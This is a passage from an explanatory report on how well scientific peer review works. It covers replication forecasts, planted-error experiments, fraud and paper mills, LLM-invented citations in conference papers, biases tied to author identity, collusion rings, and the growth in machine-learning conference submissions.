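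The project's researchers had hoped machines could do the same job faster, but their AI systems made poor predictions. Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, told The New York Times that the systems were picking up "some kind of signal" but would need to be far more accurate to work alone. SCORE began in 2019, so its results do not establish how well the language models of 2026 could make these predictions.

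Earlier results had been more encouraging. In a prediction market on replication, researchers bet an imaginary budget on which studies will replicate, and can stake more when they are confident. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020) puts the accuracy of these markets at 71 to 85 percent, about the same as the SCORE experts. The article also describes a text model that Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi trained on the wording of 96 psychology papers, ignoring their numbers. The model was right 65 to 78 percent of the time on papers it had not seen.

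How good these accuracy percentages are depends on how many studies fail to replicate. In the psychology papers used to train the model, 60 percent had failed, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would have scored 60 percent on a similar set. An accuracy of 65 percent is barely better than that, though 85 percent is impressive. A market also takes months to judge a batch of studies, and its participants know they only have to predict replication, while a journal reviewer has to weigh several other questions.

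### From forecasts to reviewers' own scores

None of the studies described here compares the scores a paper's own reviewers gave it with the result of a replication. The forecasts show what experts can tell about a finding, but reviewers' scores may not reflect that knowledge. Boudreau notes that the field experiments he reviewed do not measure true scientific quality, so they can't supply the missing comparison.

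Review scores may predict replication only weakly. A surprising result is more important if it is true, but also less likely to be true, so a reviewer who rewards importance may favour the riskier finding. Attempts to confirm earlier results earn less credit. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, told an audience at Yale that a journal had rejected her failed replication of an AI paper because it lacked novelty, according to The New York Times.

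Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, provide indirect evidence from submissions to a journal. In many fields, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. When researchers try several analyses and report one that is significant, results cluster just below that 5 percent threshold. Brodeur and colleagues found such a cluster in papers submitted to the journal, before peer review. Editors were more likely to reject papers with barely significant results without review, but reviewers gave better recommendations to papers with significant results. Overall, the review process hardly changed the distribution of results.

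At this stage, editors screened out some of the suspicious results, but reviewers' preference for statistical significance may have offset that screening. This suggests that reviewers give high scores partly for significance, which authors can manufacture. It doesn't test whether the results replicate, because many significant results are true and a weak study can produce a null result.

A direct test would match a journal's confidential scores to later replications, but range restriction would make the result hard to interpret, because replicators mostly choose published papers, which have already passed selection. If scores and replication correlated at 0.30 among all submissions, the correlation among accepted papers might again be about 0.15. With 164 replications, the standard error would be about 0.08, so a study as large as SCORE's could easily miss a correlation of that size. Also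 replicating a random sample of rejected manuscripts would restore the range of scores and show whether the papers that reviewers turn down are more often wrong.

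## Whether reviewers catch errors and fraud, and improve papers

Planting errors in a manuscript is a quicker way than replication to find out whether reviewers notice mistakes. In the three best-known experiments that did this, all at medical journals, the average reviewer reported only a fifth to a third of the planted errors.

### Planted errors

Boudreau describes two of these experiments, both published in 1998. Baxt and three colleagues, most of them editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, wrote up an invented trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and included 10 major and 13 minor errors. For example, the investigators supposedly tossed a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment, and the statistics did not support the conclusions. Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a real paper on cognitive impairment and mortality in older people, which the *BMJ* had accepted,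 and added eight errors with its authors' consent. No reviewer found more than five of the eight, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the largest of the three studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors, during a trial of reviewer training. The training made little difference. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper.

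| Experiment | Manuscript | Planted errors | Reviews | Average share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | Invented drug trial | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | 32% of major, 25% of minor |
| Godlee and colleagues | Accepted *BMJ* paper | 8 | 221 | 21% to 26%, depending on the group |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three test papers | 9 major, 5 minor in each | 418 to 522 per paper | 29% to 33% of major |

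Reviewers in the largest experiment were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in how the investigators assigned patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject it. The flaw may have persuaded them to reject, but reviewers who already disliked a paper may also have looked harder for faults. Schroter and colleagues say that editors should not expect reviewers to catch errors about a study's context in particular.

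A 1977 experiment by Mahoney gives some support to the idea that reviewers look harder at papers they dislike. He put an internal contradiction in a psychology paper and sent referees versions with the same methods but different results. About 71 percent of referees noticed the contradiction when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, compared with 31 percent when the results supported it. But Boudreau points out that Mahoney had only 67 reviews for five versions, so chance differences in who received which version could explain some of the gap.

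Reviewers don't always mention every error they see, so these experiments may underestimate how many they notice. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided this problem by asking 260 people only to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a real paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure. A discrepancy meant two or more statements that could not all be true. In one, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the paper gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

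The paper contained 39 known discrepancies, but the average reader found fewer than two, and 62 percent found none. Half the readers were medical students, and a typical reader spent only about 20 minutes on the paper, so journal reviewers might do better. But most readers who weren't students also found none.

Newer experiments have mostly planted errors for other purposes. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017) describes how researchers taught trainee doctors using five neurology papers with ten errors each. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers.

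### How much extra readers help

Most journals use two or three reviewers, who may notice different errors. If each of $k$ readers independently has a chance $p$ of finding an error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If three reviewers each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding an error, at least one will find it about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). The figure stays near 30 percent if all three miss the same errors.

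Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose a paper has four obvious errors, which each reader has a 60 percent chance of finding, and six subtle ones, which each reader has a 10 percent chance of finding. One reader still finds three of the ten on average. Three readers find 94 percent of the obvious errors but only 27 percent of the subtle ones, or 54 percent overall. Ten readers find 79 percent, compared with 97 percent if all the errors were equally easy to find.

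Errors that are hard for every reviewer limit how much a group can catch, but differences in skill between reviewers don't. If half of a journal's reviewers find 50 percent of errors and the other half find 10 percent, three reviewers chosen at random have a 66 percent chance of catching any given error, the same as if every reviewer found 30 percent. This is an average, and papers that happen to get three poor reviewers will have fewer of their errors caught.

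Cole and colleagues' paper contained at least one error of that kind. Its 260 readers each noticed 4.7 percent of the discrepancies on average. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to spot, the chance that all of them would miss a particular one would have been about 4 in a million. Yet nobody noticed that the paper implied that a patient had a negative score on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values.

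The reviewers of duplicated NeurIPS papers look more independent, since 81 percent of the issues that Liu and colleagues counted were raised by only one reviewer. But many of those issues were matters of opinion, and the count leaves out errors that nobody raised. The share of errors that three reviewers catch between them could therefore be almost anywhere from 30 to 66 percent.

Boudreau argues that reviewers can reject a bad paper without finding most of its faults. Only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviewers recommended acceptance, so Boudreau calculates that in a group of three such reviewers, at least two would want to accept the paper less than 1.5 percent of the time.

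But Baxt's manuscript had ten major errors, and a reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a paper. If a reviewer has a 32 percent chance of spotting each error independently, the chance of spotting at least one is 98 percent. If a paper has only one major error, the chance that someone spots it is 32 percent with one reviewer and 69 percent with three independent ones. If only one of the three spots it, the editor may have to side with that reviewer against the other two. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about papers that are sound apart from one fatal flaw. Boudreau suggests varying the number of planted errors to see how the rejection rate changes as papers get better.

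### Why fraud is harder to catch

Fraud is harder for reviewers to catch than a planted error, which is visible in the manuscript. A competent fraudster invents data that fit the conclusions, and reviewers seldom see the data behind a paper or rerun its code. Even people who try to check a paper's results often can't. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers picked at random from *Science* and could reproduce the findings of just 26 percent. The other results weren't necessarily wrong, but a reviewer would have had trouble confirming them.

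Some unreliable papers contain visible warning signs. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (2015) compares 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. The retracted reports had a median of four discrepancies, and the others a median of zero. The comparison probably makes fraud look easier to spot than it is, because discrepancies may have prompted some of the retractions. A well-made fake has no discrepancies and is more likely to remain unretracted. Journals also retract papers for honest mistakes.

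Other signs appear only when someone compares papers. The heart-failure paper that Cole and colleagues gave their readers describes an observational study of 391 patients. They report that another publication presents identical data as coming from a blinded randomised trial of 578 patients. A reviewer who saw only one of the manuscripts could not have discovered this. Cole and colleagues note that discrepancies can have innocent causes. When they wrote, the journal had let the observational paper stand after obtaining a second statistical review.

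### Weak journals and paper mills

In 2013 the science journalist John Bohannon reported a test of journals rather than individual reviewers. He had sent versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals, which make their articles free to read. The paper had elementary flaws, including missing controls and implausible claims about dosage, but 157 journals accepted it. That is more than half of the 304, some of which never finished reviewing it.

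Bohannon concluded that many open-access journals applied "little or no scrutiny", but his test had no control group. He did not send the paper to subscription journals, so the result can't show that open-access journals are worse. He also did not submit a sound version of the paper, so we can't tell whether the journals that rejected the fake did so because of its flaws. The later test with an already published *Nature* paper included subscription journals, but it used a duplicate rather than a flawed paper.

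Aczel and colleagues describe "predatory" journals, which charge authors a fee and do little or no reviewing. They cite an estimate that about 8,000 such journals had published nearly half a million articles by 2014. These journals lose the fee when they reject a paper, so they have little reason to review carefully, and authors can publish papers there that failed careful review elsewhere.

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. Nobody knows how many such papers exist. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* (2026) reports, citing a study of misconduct at Chinese universities, that the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 9,600 papers in 2023. That total may include papers that didn't come from paper mills, and it leaves out the fakes Hindawi didn't catch. But it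 is large for one publisher in one year, given that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts retractions at no more than a few in every thousand papers.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes generate references to papers that do not exist. Anyone can check whether a reference is real without knowing the subject, so invented references that reach print show how rarely reviewers check them. Baxt's manuscript, which predates language models, also contained a few fabricated citations.

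GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It found at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers, according to The Decoder. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 53 papers in GPTZero's data. On either count, about 1 percent of the scanned papers got through review with at least one invented citation, although each had at least three reviewers. Some of the citations were easy to spot. One paper cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another contained 15 invented citations.

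GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding many cases because it sells the tool it used for the scan, and its own staff confirmed the results. Automated flags need checking. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that researchers examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers by hand and could confirm only 30 as invented.

Audits by academic researchers nevertheless show the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, half of them from the most recent conference. In *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. In their data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according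 to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* (2026) reports that publishers had not responded in 98.4 percent of cases at the time of the audit. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills. For instance, two authors appeared on eleven papers in the same surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gut bacteria.

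These studies don't show what share of invented citations reviewers catch, because that depends on how many submissions contained them. If 1 percent of all NeurIPS submissions had an invented citation, the same share as among accepted papers, review did nothing to screen them out. If 4 percent did, submissions with an invented citation were about a quarter as likely to be accepted as the rest.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) allows a rough comparison between reviewed and unreviewed work. It estimates what percentage of references in 2025 papers did not exist, by comparing the share that matched no known title with the share before language models became common. The estimates were 0.27 percent for PubMed Central, an archive largely of journal articles, and 0.21 percent for bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before review. PubMed Central should have the lower rate if reviewers removed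 most invented references, but the two collections differ in their authors and subjects, so the comparison can't rule out that review helps.

An invented citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked that reference. It doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong. GPTZero did not check them, and the authors may have done the experiments properly and let a language model fill in the bibliography.

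### What changes between submission and publication

Reviewers who miss many errors can still make a paper better. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports from a group of medical journals that publish every draft and the reviewers' comments. A typical paper had two reviewers and went through two rounds of review. The median time between the two versions was 148 days, and authors typically deleted 11 percent of the original words and added 20 percent.

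The researchers checked whether each report contained details that readers need to judge a trial. For four of these details, the published counts show how many omissions the authors corrected.

| Detail | Missing from first version | Added by final version | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the investigators generated the random sequence | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| How they hid upcoming assignments from staff | 59 | 9 | 50 |
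| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 | 46 |
| How they chose the sample size | 41 | 9 | 32 |

Across the four rows, authors supplied 40 of the 203 missing details, or about a fifth. All the journals endorsed a standard checklist for reporting trials, so reviewers did not need unusual expertise to know what to look for. Missing information may be harder to notice than wrong information. Similarly, Litvak found that the seven planted errors that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions.

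*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) found a similar result for ordinary review. Two specialists judged 119 trial manuscripts on nine aspects of reporting. The usual reviewers agreed with the specialists on an average of 5.03 of the nine, compared with the 4.5 expected from random guessing.

Reviewers had more effect on what authors claimed. In 27 of the 93 papers in Hopewell and colleagues' sample, authors toned down their conclusions to match the results after reviewers asked them to. This matters because many readers of medical papers look mainly at the conclusions. In three papers, reviewers' requests led authors to overstate their conclusions.

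Some requests did harm in other ways. In 15 cases, authors added unplanned analyses that reviewers wanted, and the final papers did not disclose this. Each added analysis is another chance of a "significant" result, and readers can allow for that only if they know which analyses were planned.

The study probably misses some of what review achieves. Hopewell and colleagues looked only at published papers, so they could not count bad trials that reviewers had kept out. They did not assess the medical content, where a clinician's comments might help most, and they usually could not see what the academic editors had asked for. Reviewers who knew their comments would become public may also have asked for less. But the small effect on substance is consistent with Brodeur and colleagues' finding that, at a journal with confidential submissions, the distribution of statistical results hardly changed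 between submission and publication.

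## Author identity, reviewer interests and manipulation

Consulting more reviewers reduces noise but not the errors that reviewers share. A shared error that favours some papers over others, such as a preference for famous authors, is a bias.

### Noise and bias in the score model

Suppose every reviewer gives a small bonus to papers by well-known authors. The score model introduced earlier then needs another term:

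$$y_{ij} = f_i + \beta w_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if paper $i$ has a well-known author and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta$ is the size of the bonus, and $f_i$ now stands for quality alone. Averaging the scores of $k$ reviewers divides the variance of leniency and personal opinion by $k$ but does not change the bonus.

A bigger panel can make the bonus more decisive, because averaging more reviews reduces the noise that can hide it. In the invented example used earlier, leniency and personal opinion had a combined variance of 7. If two equally good papers go to different reviewers and one gets a bonus of half a point, that paper gets the higher average 55 percent of the time with one reviewer each, 59 percent with three and 68 percent with twelve. Larger panels are still better at ranking papers of different quality.

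This applies only to a bias that most reviewers share. If half of them favour famous authors and half resent them just as strongly, the effects cancel on average and behave like noise.

The bonus for well-known authors could make scores more accurate on average if those authors are more careful than others. Boudreau points out that before double-blind review spread, people thought it was useful for reviewers to know who the author was, because this helps predict the quality of work that nobody can fully check. The bonus would still be unfair to a careful author who is unknown.

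### Twelve published papers, submitted again

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, chose one article from each of 12 psychology journals and resubmitted it to the same journal 18 to 32 months after publication. Each original had at least one author from a top-ten department, but the resubmissions carried invented names and institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential".

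Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published psychology papers and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them, using invented author names and institutions. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which ended the test for three papers. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, and 16 of the 18 referees recommended rejection, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

Peters and Ceci's study had no control group of published papers resubmitted under respectable names, so it can't show how many would have been rejected anyway, or whether prestige had got the papers accepted the first time. According to Boudreau, Peters and Ceci had also planned to resubmit rejected papers under the names of famous authors, but editors discovered the study and institutions intervened first.

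Every paper in the sample had already been accepted once, so chance could only change the outcome to a rejection the second time. The journals rejected about 80 percent of submissions. If their decisions were pure chance, they would reject at least eight of nine papers 44 percent of the time. Reviewers do better than chance, but not by much. If each paper has two reviewers and the ICC is 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, a journal that accepts the top fifth of submissions would reject about 56 percent of the papers it had accepted before. It would reject at least eight of nine about 4 percent of the time, or about 10 percent with the lower ICC estimate of 0.23.

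Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rejections, but a small additional effect would be enough. Boudreau suggests several possible sources of that effect besides prestige. The papers' references and framing had aged. Referees who recognised a paper may have recommended rejection without accusing a stranger of plagiarism. Referees may also have reacted to the invented institutions' names, which sounded odder than that of an ordinary low-ranking university. The study shows that a published paper can easily fail a second review, but not how much of the failure came from the missing names.

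### Names at a computer science conference

A better test is to show the same paper to some reviewers with its authors' names and to others without. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, did this at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups, and only one group could see the authors' names. Most of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group.

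Tomkins and colleagues estimated how the authors' identity changed the odds of a favourable recommendation from reviewers who saw the names, after adjusting for the scores from reviewers who didn't. The last column of the table applies each result to a paper that would otherwise have a 25 percent chance of a favourable recommendation.

| Characteristic | Odds multiplied by | Statistically significant? | A 25% chance becomes |
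|---|---|---|---|
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 2.10 | Yes | 41% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | Yes | 35% |
| Author at a top-50 university | 1.58 | Yes | 34% |
| Reviewer from the same country | 1.15 | No | 28% |
| At least one female author | 0.78 | No | 21% |

Average scores in the two groups were almost the same, so author names had more effect on which papers reviewers favored than on how generous they were overall. The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured recommendations rather than final decisions.

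Authors' names also affected who reviewed which papers. Reviewers who could see the names asked to review about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who could not, and mildly preferred papers from top universities and companies. Some of the favourable reviews may therefore have come from people who chose a paper because they already admired its authors.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a more serious problem in the statistics. The adjustment takes a paper's true quality to be the average of two scores from reviewers who could not see author names. That average is noisy, so the adjustment removes only part of the difference in quality between papers. If papers from top universities really are better, some of the remaining difference will look like favouritism. In simulations without any bias, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5 percent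 of the time could do so at least half the time.

How much this flaw matters depends on how large the real differences in quality were. Scores from two reviewers who couldn't see names correlated at 0.38, which gives their average a reliability of 0.55. By a rough calculation, the flaw alone could produce the whole company effect only if company papers were about 0.9 standard deviations better than the rest. The university effect would require a difference of about 0.6. These gaps are large enough to suggest that the flaw exaggerated the effects rather than created them, but it could have combined with the uneven choice of papers. Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that the bias was absent. They recommend comparing the two groups' verdicts on each paper directly, which avoids estimating its true quality.

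### One paper by a laureate and a novice

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a single paper to avoid differences in quality. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript, in versions that named Smith, Inoua or nobody as the author.

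The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least two of three such reviewers, working independently, would recommend rejection.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Majority of three for rejection |
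|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% | 72% |
| None | 48% | 24% | 47% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% | 13% |

A majority vote widens the gap between the two authors from about 43 percentage points to 59, as the score model predicts for a shared bias.

Reviewers who saw Smith's name rated the paper as more important and were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything that person does. They doubt that personal loyalty explains the result, because few reviewers would have known Smith and he could not find out who the reviewers were.

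The experiment probably shows close to the largest effect a name can have, since few authors are as famous as Smith. It also overstates the harm to unknown authors at a journal that names them in its invitations, because reviewers who agreed to review after seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who saw it only on the manuscript. When the invitation named the author, Inoua's disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was not statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. Favouring famous authors still harms everyone else if a journal can publish only a limited number of papers.

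Experiments elsewhere differ on which authors benefit when reviewers see their names. Boudreau describes a trial at the *American Economic Review* in which hiding names made little difference to authors from the top five departments. Acceptance fell most for authors from departments ranked 6 to 50, non-academic institutions in the United States and institutions abroad, though most of these estimates were imprecise. In a 2025 psychology conference trial by Pleskac and colleagues, seniority mattered instead. Each step up in the co-authors' average rank added 0.19 standard deviations to a score when reviewers saw names, and almost nothing when they didn't.

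*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences, some of which hid authors' names from reviewers. First-time authors at a conference had a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see names. The comparison adjusts for each conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own rules, and those that hide names may attract newcomers for other reasons.

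### Gender, race and conflicts of interest

The evidence on gender is much weaker than the evidence on fame. At the web-search conference, the estimate for papers with a female author was compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of a favourable review to an 11 percent increase. When Tomkins and colleagues combined this result with those of six other experiments, they found a statistically significant disadvantage for women. The trials at the *American Economic Review* and the journal *Functional Ecology* found no clear change in the gap between men and women when reviewers couldn't see names. In Pleskac's trial, the gender effects were small and inconsistent.

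Comparisons without a control group can mislead. The share of papers with a female first author rose at *Behavioral Ecology* after the journal began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2001, but other researchers found that it had also risen at similar journals that did not change their rules. The controlled experiments can also miss bias, because they measure only the bias that names cause. If reviewers undervalue a subject that women study more often than men, hiding the names will not reveal it.

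Nakamura and colleagues (2021) had new reviewers score 400 grant applications from Black scientists and 400 from white scientists that had originally received similar scores from the US National Institutes of Health. When the reviewers saw the applicants' identities, the white scientists' applications scored higher on average. Hiding identities narrowed the gap, mainly by lowering the white scientists' scores, but the effect did not differ between the two groups by a statistically significant amount. In Pleskac's trial, papers with an Asian first author scored 0.17 standard deviations lower when reviewers saw names. Boudreau warns that neither result isolates the effect of race, because race is linked with other characteristics of authors and their work.

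Reviewers can also have a personal stake in a paper, for instance because a colleague wrote it. Such ties are common in a small field. At the web-search conference, 59 of the 121 reviewers who saw authors' names had a recorded conflict of interest with at least one submission. So did 47 of the reviewers who did not see names, a difference that chance could explain.

Authors' financial interests are another possible source of distortion. In a 2019 experiment, John and colleagues disclosed authors' conflicts of interest to some journal reviewers but not others. Reviewers said that such conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them, but disclosure made no detectable difference to their ratings. The trial was large enough for this null result to be some evidence that disclosure has little effect. The result doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, since a company can pay for a sound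 study.

### New and unwelcome findings

Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on Peters and Ceci, satirically advised authors who want to get published to avoid important problems, surprising results, challenges to existing beliefs and clear writing. If he was right, peer review would systematically reject the papers that could change a field most.

*Is novel research worth doing?*, which uses data from 49 journals, gives his claim little support as a general rule. It finds no strong link between a submission's novelty and its reviewers' recommendations. At physics journals, where there was some link, reviewers preferred papers that were both novel and conventional. Novel papers also received more citations in their first year.

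These findings cover only work that authors chose to submit. Researchers who expect resistance may abandon a risky project or present it more cautiously, and journal records can't show this. Experiments can't easily settle the question either because, as Boudreau notes, nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing something else about it.

Mahoney's small 1977 experiment, described earlier, suggests that referees look harder for faults when they dislike the results. At the detection rates he reported in *Publication Prejudices*, three independent referees would all miss the planted contradiction about 2 percent of the time when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, and 33 percent of the time when they supported it. If the true difference is nearly that large, acceptance is weaker evidence of a paper's quality when referees like its conclusion.

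### Collusion and invented reviewers

Honest reviewers can be biased without knowing it, but manipulation is deliberate. The authors who try it are mainly those who doubt that their papers would pass an honest review.

In a collusion ring, researchers agree to support each other's papers. The reviewers are real and may be competent, but their scores reflect the agreement and carry no information about the work. A single such score can change the decision. If three honest reviewers each give a paper 3 on the six-point NeurIPS scale, they lean towards rejection. If a colluder replaces one of them and gives a 6, the average rises to 4, which leans towards acceptance. A chair who reads the comments may notice that the praise lacks substance. If the chair doesn't notice and places are limited, the paper takes an honest author's place. Colluders on the same panel also give similar scores, which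 can make review look more reliable even though it is less valid.

Adding honest reviewers dilutes the influence of a single colluding reviewer, but it doesn't help when all of a paper's reviewers are fake identities that the author or an accomplice controls. In that case no independent person has reviewed the paper, so its acceptance gives no evidence about whether it is sound.

A small amount of manipulation can greatly increase the share of a journal's papers that are unsound. Suppose a journal receives 500 sound manuscripts and 500 unsound ones, and its honest reviewers accept 300 of the sound ones and 50 of the unsound. About 14 percent of its published papers are then unsound. If authors submit another 50 unsound manuscripts with invented reviewers and the journal accepts them all, the share rises to 25 percent, even though less than 5 percent of submissions were manipulated. Readers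 can't tell which papers are unsound, so they have reason to trust all the journal's papers less.

Retraction figures are a poor guide to how often reviewers are faked. Hindawi's total of more than 9,600 retractions in 2023 covers every reason, not only fake reviewers. And when a journal does retract a paper because its reviewers were fake, nobody had checked the results, but they may still be correct.

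Publishing papers before judging them would not remove these problems. In *Publishing Without Journals*, Lorig (2026) argues for replacing journals with an open archive that has public comments and votes. But he concedes that readers might favour famous authors even more than reviewers do, and that groups could coordinate their votes to promote allies or bury rivals. He proposes verified identities, votes weighted by a reader's record and penalties for coordinated voting.

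## Speed, cost and the growth in submissions

Even honest, unbiased reviewing takes up reviewers' time and delays authors. Submissions to the largest machine-learning conferences have grown so fast that many researchers fear reviews will get worse. There are models of how that could happen, but so far there is little sign of it in the reviews.

### How long authors wait

NeurIPS took four months to decide on papers in 2021, from the submission deadline on 28 May to the announcement on 28 September. Conference authors at least know the timetable in advance. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR set a deadline of 25 September 2026 and planned to release the reviews 41 days later, on 5 November, and the decisions after that.

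Journals have no common timetable for peer review. In the trial reports Hopewell and colleagues studied, the median time between the first and last versions was 148 days. That figure includes the time authors spent on revisions, and covers only papers the journal accepted. A rejection can add much more time, as the nine-month lag at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* suggests.

### What the reviewing costs

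Researchers estimate the cost of reviewing by multiplying the number of reviews by the hours each one takes and the value of an hour. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate only the hours for NeurIPS 2026. They assume that each of 30,709 submissions gets three two-hour reviews, which comes to about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, that time would be worth $9.2 million.

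The two-hour figure is an assumption, and four hours would double the total. The total also leaves out area chairs' work and authors' replies. About three-quarters of the hours go to papers that the conference rejects, so reviewing takes about 24 hours per accepted paper, compared with six per submission. Rejected authors also get criticism they can use, so the time spent on their papers isn't all wasted.

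Mastroianni cites an estimate of 15,000 years of reviewing per year, which would be 131 million hours if those are calendar years but 30 million if they are working years of 2,000 hours.

### How fast submissions are growing

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and slightly fewer in 2021. By 2025 it had 21,575, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, received about 29,000 for its 2026 meeting. The newest figures are less certain, because several don't come from the organisers.

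| Conference | Submissions | Organisers' own count? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | Yes |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | No |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | Yes |
| ICLR 2027 | About 60,000 | No |
| ICML 2026 | More than 24,000 or more than 33,000 | No |

Arbuzov and colleagues take the NeurIPS 2026 figure from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. The ICLR 2027 figure appears in a social-media post by Hiemstra (2026), and Arbuzov and colleagues also expected more than 60,000. If that figure is right, ICLR submissions tripled in a year. The two figures for ICML, the third of the leading machine-learning conferences, conflict. *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* gives more than 24,000, over twice the 2025 number, while the blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* gives more than 33,000.

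Submissions to journals are growing too. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days, according to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026). Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports a 42 percent rise in submissions at one journal since the launch of ChatGPT.

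More submissions don't necessarily mean more work for each reviewer, because authors can review too. According to its fact sheet, NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, about one for every submission. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each (ICLR, 2026).

New authors often aren't yet qualified to review. ICLR found that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author on its list of reviewers. Among papers that went to full review, it accepted these at about half the rate of the others. For 2027, it therefore limited authors who have never published at a major conference to one paper with no listed reviewer among its authors, and everyone to 20 papers in total. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the new-author rule saved only about 4 percent of reviewing hours. The limit of 20 would have affected fewer than 0.2 percent of ICLR's authors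 the year before.

### Why noisy review attracts weaker papers

Growth in submissions could also cause further growth. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, start from the fact that authors choose where to send their work. Authors who expect a rejection usually don't submit, so they do some of the journal's filtering themselves. If reviews become less accurate, a weak paper is more likely to be accepted, and more authors will submit one.

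Their model, adapted from earlier work on grants by Adda and Ottaviani, has one elite journal and a second journal that publishes everything else.

1. The quality of papers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Each author has a rough idea of the paper's quality, which equals the true quality plus a random error.
3. Submitting to the elite journal costs the author $c$, including the delay if it says no. Getting in is worth $v$.
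4. The journal sends every submission to reviewers, whose score equals the true quality plus another random error.
5. The journal has room for a fixed share $k$ of all the papers written, and sets its cutoff score so that it fills exactly that space.

An author submits if the chance of acceptance multiplied by $v$ is at least $c$. If $\hat{x}$ is the lowest opinion of their own paper at which authors still submit, and $a(\hat{x})$ is their chance of acceptance, then

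$$v \cdot a(\hat{x}) = c$$

If getting in is worth five times the cost of trying, everyone with at least a 20 percent chance will submit. Solving the model for three of the settings that Bergstrom and Gross illustrate, with room for 20 percent of papers and authors' errors as large as the differences in quality, gives these results:

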